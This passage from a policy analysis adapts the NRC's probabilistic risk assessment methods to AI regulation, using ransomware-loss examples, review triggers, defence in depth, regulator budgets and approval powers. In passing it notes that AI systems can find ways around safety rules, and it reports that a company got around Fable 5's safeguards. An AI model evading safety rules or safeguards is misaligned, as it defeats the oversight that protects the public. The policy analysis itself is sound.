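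The result can also depend on whether the rule applies to total losses or to the uplift. Without the AI system, criminals would have succeeded in 1% of attempts and caused $5 million of losses, so the update raises the total by half but doubles the uplift from $5 million to $10 million. A smaller update that raised the chance of success to 2.3% would increase the total by 15%, which is below the trigger, and the uplift by 30%, which is above it. The standard should specify which figure counts before anyone applies the rule.

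### Many small changes

Suppose the developer updates its system every month and each update raises the expected loss by 10%. If it compares each version only with the one before, no update will trigger a review, even though the expected loss will exceed $31 million after a year. If it compares each version with the last one that outsiders reviewed, the third update will trigger a review because the estimate will be 33% above the reviewed figure. The developer would then need four reviews a year, or 12 person-weeks if each takes three people a week.

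Changes can also be more dangerous together than separately. A new tool might raise the chance of success from 2% to 2.2%, and a larger computing budget might do the same. Multiplying the two increases gives 2.42%, still under the trigger. But if the tool helps mainly in long sessions, which the larger budget allows, the true figure might be 3%. The developer should test the combination it plans to release, much as the NRC expects operators to consider the cumulative effect of pending changes.

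Applying the trigger to each input catches changes that offset each other in the total. Suppose the chance of getting into a network rises to 30%, but the developer also lowers the chance of permanent data loss from 40% to about 27% because it now assumes that victims have better backups. The total stays at $10 million, but both inputs have moved by more than a quarter, so reviewers would check whether the backups have really improved.

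### When only the surroundings change

If the number of criminals using the AI system doubles from 200 to 400, the expected loss doubles to $20 million, even if the developer has changed nothing and its log of weights, tools and safeguards has no new entries. The developer should therefore recheck each outside input on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months for the number of actors and once a year for the average loss. A government agency with a reference model could send the same updates to every developer.

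Some outside changes are temporary. Suppose criminals discover a flaw in widely used network software, which raises their chance of breaking in from 20% to 40% for six weeks, until victims install a fix. Losses then run at $20 million a year, twice the normal rate. EPRI's *CRM Tutorial* (2026), on managing risk as a plant's configuration changes, describes two ways to measure such periods. A plant can compare its current risk with its base risk, for example with a yellow warning at twice the base, orange at 10 times and red at 20 times. It can also add up the extra risk over time. The software flaw would set off the yellow warning but add only about $1.2 million in losses. Four such periods in a year would add about $4.6 million, and a developer that tracked only its current rate could miss that total.

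EPRI points out that when warning levels are multiples of base risk, a plant that becomes safer reaches them more easily. The three-level rule has the same problem. A developer that cut its expected loss from $10 million to $5 million would need a new review after an increase of $1.25 million instead of $2.5 million. Requiring the total to change by at least $2 million as well as by a quarter would reduce this problem.

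Older AI systems are the easiest to neglect. Customers may keep using one long after its successor appears, and criminals may get better at using it. The Code's six-monthly updates cover only a developer's most capable models. An older model still needs a new assessment if something materially undermines the original one, but the developer will notice this only if someone there is still checking.

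## What a regulator needs to use a reviewed estimate

Even a sound, up-to-date estimate doesn't settle what a regulator should do. If everyone agreed that the AI system in the ransomware example would cause losses of $10 million a year, the regulator would still have to decide whether that is tolerable, whether the safeguards would still work if the estimate were wrong, and what to do if losses turned out higher. The NRC has a written method for making such decisions with a PRA, and the staff and legal powers to apply it.

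### Five principles and three regions

When a nuclear operator asks the NRC to approve a change to a plant or its procedures, it can support the request with PRA. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, gives five principles for judging the request. The change must comply with existing regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption. It must be consistent with defence in depth and keep sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and the operator must monitor the change's effects.

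Only the principle about small increases depends directly on the PRA's results. The NRC divides increases in core damage frequency into three regions.

| Increase per reactor-year | What the NRC normally does |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the request, usually without asking for the plant's total frequency |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers the request if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
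| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not consider the request |

In the invented plant from the first section, each of two safety systems fails once in 100 demands, and core damage occurs 0.00001 times a year. Testing the pumps less often would raise each system's failure rate to 1.2 in 100 and the core damage frequency to 0.0000144 a year. The increase of 0.0000044 falls in the middle region, and the total is well below the limit if the plant has no other large risks. Running both systems from one power supply would add about 0.0001, ten times the largest increase the NRC would normally consider.

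The NRC would still consider factors other than the risk estimate when reviewing the change in testing. One is defence in depth, which protects against failures that nobody foresaw and that a PRA therefore leaves out. If the new schedule had one crew testing both systems on the same day, a single mistake could disable both. The NRC also prefers equipment that works by design to procedures that staff must remember to follow. After approval, the operator would have to track how often the pumps actually fail, using measures that reveal a problem long before it threatens public health.

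The boundaries between the regions are deliberately blurry. NRC staff examine a request more closely the nearer it is to a boundary, and an operator can argue that the PRA omits some benefits of the change. Operators do not have this flexibility when they approve their own changes. If the calculated risk exceeds a guideline, they may not treat the guideline as met.

The NRC calls this approach risk-informed. Under a risk-based approach, the regulator would decide solely on the numerical results. The Commission declined to endorse risk-based decisions in *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), a white paper defining the terms, because PRAs are too uncertain, partly about what they omit. The agency's July 2026 proposal on changes made without prior approval would move a little closer to risk-based decisions. Its limit of 5 in 10 million is half the upper limit of the lowest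 region.

### An AI version of the principles

The table below suggests what an AI regulator could put in each place.

| Principle | Possible AI requirement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | The developer meets its legal duties and has resolved the findings that affect the decision | Few laws specify what an AI system must withstand |
| Defence in depth | Account checks, filters, monitoring and a way to cut off access do not share a weakness | The developer may not know what they share |
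| Safety margins | Safeguards hold against a team with twice the reference attacker's time and money | The margin shrinks as attackers improve |
| Small increase | Expected harm is only slightly above that of the last approved system | The first system has no approved predecessor |
| Monitoring | The developer releases the system in stages and counts incidents at each stage | Nobody can recall published model weights |

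The NRC's limits on increases in risk would not transfer well to AI. The largest increase the NRC normally accepts is a tenth of its limit on total risk. For the $15 million limit used earlier for ransomware losses, that would be $1.5 million, and losses would rise by that much if criminals' chance of success went from 2% to 2.3%. A nuclear plant usually does the same job after a change, but developers release new AI systems because the new systems can do more. The regulator would have to accept larger increases or require better safeguards with each gain in capability.

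A developer might propose to offset an increase in one risk with a reduction in another. The NRC lets operators combine several changes in one request, but they should not offset added risk from more likely events by reducing the risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. By the same logic, a developer should not offset an increase in ransomware by better protecting its model weights from theft.

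### Requirements that do not depend on a probability

Some of the NRC's requirements are deterministic, meaning a plant must survive a specified failure however unlikely it is. Touzet and colleagues describe similar rules in other industries. An aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, and banks must show they could survive a fixed scenario such as a severe recession. The US Navy's submarine safety programme certifies boats on evidence it can verify, not on probability estimates. Navy engineers still use such estimates for technologies with no track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

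Touzet and colleagues think AI regulation also needs both kinds of requirement, but they give three reasons why developers can supply few deterministic guarantees. General-purpose systems have no stable, finite list of credible accidents to design against. These systems can also find ways around a safety rule, so even a well-defined boundary may not hold. And some catastrophes, such as losing control of a system, are impossible to test directly. The researchers therefore want more work on provably safe AI systems, and they argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero.

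Deterministic rules do not achieve zero risk in other fields. A reactor that can survive every accident its designers considered could still suffer one they did not, and the NRC acknowledges in its white paper that choosing which accidents to consider involves unquantified judgments of probability.

Developers can also offer firmer guarantees about an AI system's surroundings than about the model itself. A regulator could require that dangerous tests run on a network with no physical connection to the internet, or that two people approve any copying of the weights. Inspectors can check both. Neither rule would stop a customer from misusing a released system, so a regulator would have to rely more on staged attacks and estimates to assess that risk.

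### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Touzet and colleagues leave the tolerable level of risk to policymakers, because it depends on preferences that a risk model cannot supply. The Commission set that level for nuclear power in 1986. Its safety goals define acceptable risk as 0.1% of the other risks that the public faces, and the limits on core damage derive from these goals. The President nominates the commissioners and the Senate confirms them, so the public has at least an indirect say. AI developers currently decide largely for themselves what counts as "low" risk.

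A regulator that copied the 0.1% rule would also have to decide what the limit applies to and which baseline to use. Suppose a country loses $5 billion a year to ransomware, making the limit for one AI developer $5 million. The developer's total of $10 million would exceed the limit, but its uplift of $5 million would just meet it. Five developers at the limit would together add 0.5% to the country's losses. If AI then doubled those losses, each developer's limit would also double, unless the regulator had fixed the baseline in advance.

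A legislature, or a commission answerable to it, seems the right body to settle these points, because most ransomware victims have no contract with the developer and cannot bargain over the risk. It should settle them before seeing the developers' estimates.

### Using an estimate with a hundredfold range

Suppose the developer can say only that annual losses have a 90% chance of falling between $1 million and $100 million, with a median of $10 million. If the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, there is about a 61% chance that losses are below the $15 million limit, which is too low to show compliance. The NRC starts its comparisons from averages, and the average here is about $27 million, so the estimate would fail under its method.

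A regulator can still use the same estimate to rank safeguards. A filter that halves the number of break-ins would save between $500,000 and $50 million a year. A monitor that cuts attackers' chance of gaining control by 30% would save between $300,000 and $30 million a year. The filter saves more whatever the true loss is, because both safeguards reduce the same total. The ranking becomes unreliable if the safeguards protect against different things. If the filter works against misuse of the product and the monitor against theft of weights, the better choice depends on which causes more harm, and the developer may be as uncertain about that as about the total loss.

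A wide range is also good enough when all of it lies on one side of the limit. An estimate of $50,000 to $5 million is just as imprecise but well below $15 million. When the limit falls inside the range, the regulator can ask for better evidence on the most uncertain inputs or for safeguards that bring the top of the range under the limit. In the first example, those safeguards would have to cut the risk by 85%. The regulator can also restrict the release, much as the NRC allows operators to make up for low confidence in an analysis by limiting how widely they apply a change.

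### Money and staff

The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* lists a budget of $971.5 million and 2,802 full-time posts for the 2026 financial year, which ended in September, and requests $892.3 million and 2,606 posts for 2027. Few of these people are likely to be risk analysts, but the totals give an idea of what close oversight requires. About half the posts requested for 2027, 1,276, are for overseeing operating reactors. In May, senators questioned the commissioners about staff losses, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). The NRC may therefore have fewer people to check PRAs just as it proposes to let operators rely on them more.

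CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has a budget of $15 million, about a sixty-fifth of the NRC's 2026 budget. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) says this is too little to assess AI systems reliably and calls for at least $100 million a year. Even if CAISI spent its whole budget on the 20 major releases a year assumed earlier, it would have $750,000 for each, less than the rough cost of one moderate-assurance audit. With $100 million, it would have $5 million per release.

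Budgets alone are a poor guide because the agencies do different jobs. Unlike CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office has to enforce a law, the AI Act, so it needs lawyers and investigators as well as technical staff.

The NRC expects fees from the companies it regulates to cover about 85% of its 2027 budget. If five AI developers split the same share of a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $17 million. Such fees create less of a conflict of interest than fees paid to an auditor, because a company cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) still proposes keeping industry money away from anyone who defines what "safe" means, and having the companies pay for shared testing tools instead.

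A regulator can delegate much of the technical work. A standards committee can write the requirements, peer reviewers can grade the risk model, auditors can check the records, and a national laboratory can run tests or build a reference model. The regulator's own staff should be able to do the following:

- recognise a missing scenario or a shared weakness that the reviewers overlooked
- recalculate the estimate with different inputs and see whether the decision changes
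- judge which open findings matter to the decision
- weigh the result together with safeguards and margins that it does not capture
- set conditions for monitoring, and defend a refusal in court

These skills take time to acquire. The NRC's training for its senior reactor analysts covers the principles of PRA and the history of the agency's studies of severe accidents. According to the job description in NRC's *Reliability and Risk Analyst*, their colleagues who review licensing applications help determine whether the agency accepts, modifies or denies each one. Nguyen and colleagues think people who can test frontier systems rigorously will be the scarcest resource, because AI companies employ more and more of them. They suggest scholarships in return for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules that make evaluation a career instead of a step towards a job at a developer.

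### The power to refuse

The NRC puts the burden of justifying a risk assessment on the operator, and can refuse a request that relies on a poor one.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the public may already be using it by the time the Commission reaches a decision. Australia's AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025, could help check risk estimates, but without further legal powers it could not hold back a system whose estimate was missing or unsound.

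US federal arrangements, including the White House Accord, remain largely voluntary, but the government has shown that it can stop a release. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton says another company had found a way around the system's safeguards and reported this to officials who had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. It therefore had more power over Fable 5 than the AI Act gives the Commission before a release, but it had no procedure for considering a reviewed estimate.

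### US proposals and the case against an approval power

Sexton wants Congress to make vetting mandatory and to bar systems that fail it from the market. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could do the vetting. He wants any block on a system to be temporary and reversible where possible, and he would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, relies on private verifiers. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the system, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether the public should get the system. The bill seems better suited to obvious emergencies than to a system whose estimated risk is moderately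 above a limit.

Demis Hassabis's July proposal would have companies submit their systems to an industry-funded body up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deployment in the United States. Thirty days would be enough to consider an estimate that others had already reviewed, but not to produce one with SaferAI's method, which takes eight weeks.

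There are serious arguments against giving a government the power to approve AI systems. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, acknowledges that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, while developers release new systems every few months. He warns that an administration could use the power for reasons unrelated to safety, and he sees the Fable 5 directive as an example of the danger. Nguyen and colleagues add that the science of measurement is immature and that a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than each version.

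Wide uncertainty makes political interference easier. If estimates for two companies both run from $1 million to $100 million and the limit is $15 million, an official could cite the low end to approve a favoured company and the high end to refuse its rival. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, meet deadlines and allow appeals would help, but would not reduce the uncertainty.

A legislature could start with a more limited power, letting the regulator refuse a release only if the developer had not submitted a risk model, had failed a requirement that matters to the decision, or had left an important finding unresolved. Developers would then have a reason to fix these defects, and officials would have less room for favouritism because outside reviewers would already have recorded them. But the regulator could not use this power against a developer whose well-documented estimate showed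 that its system was too dangerous to release. To block that release, it would need an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act or a limit on the risk itself.
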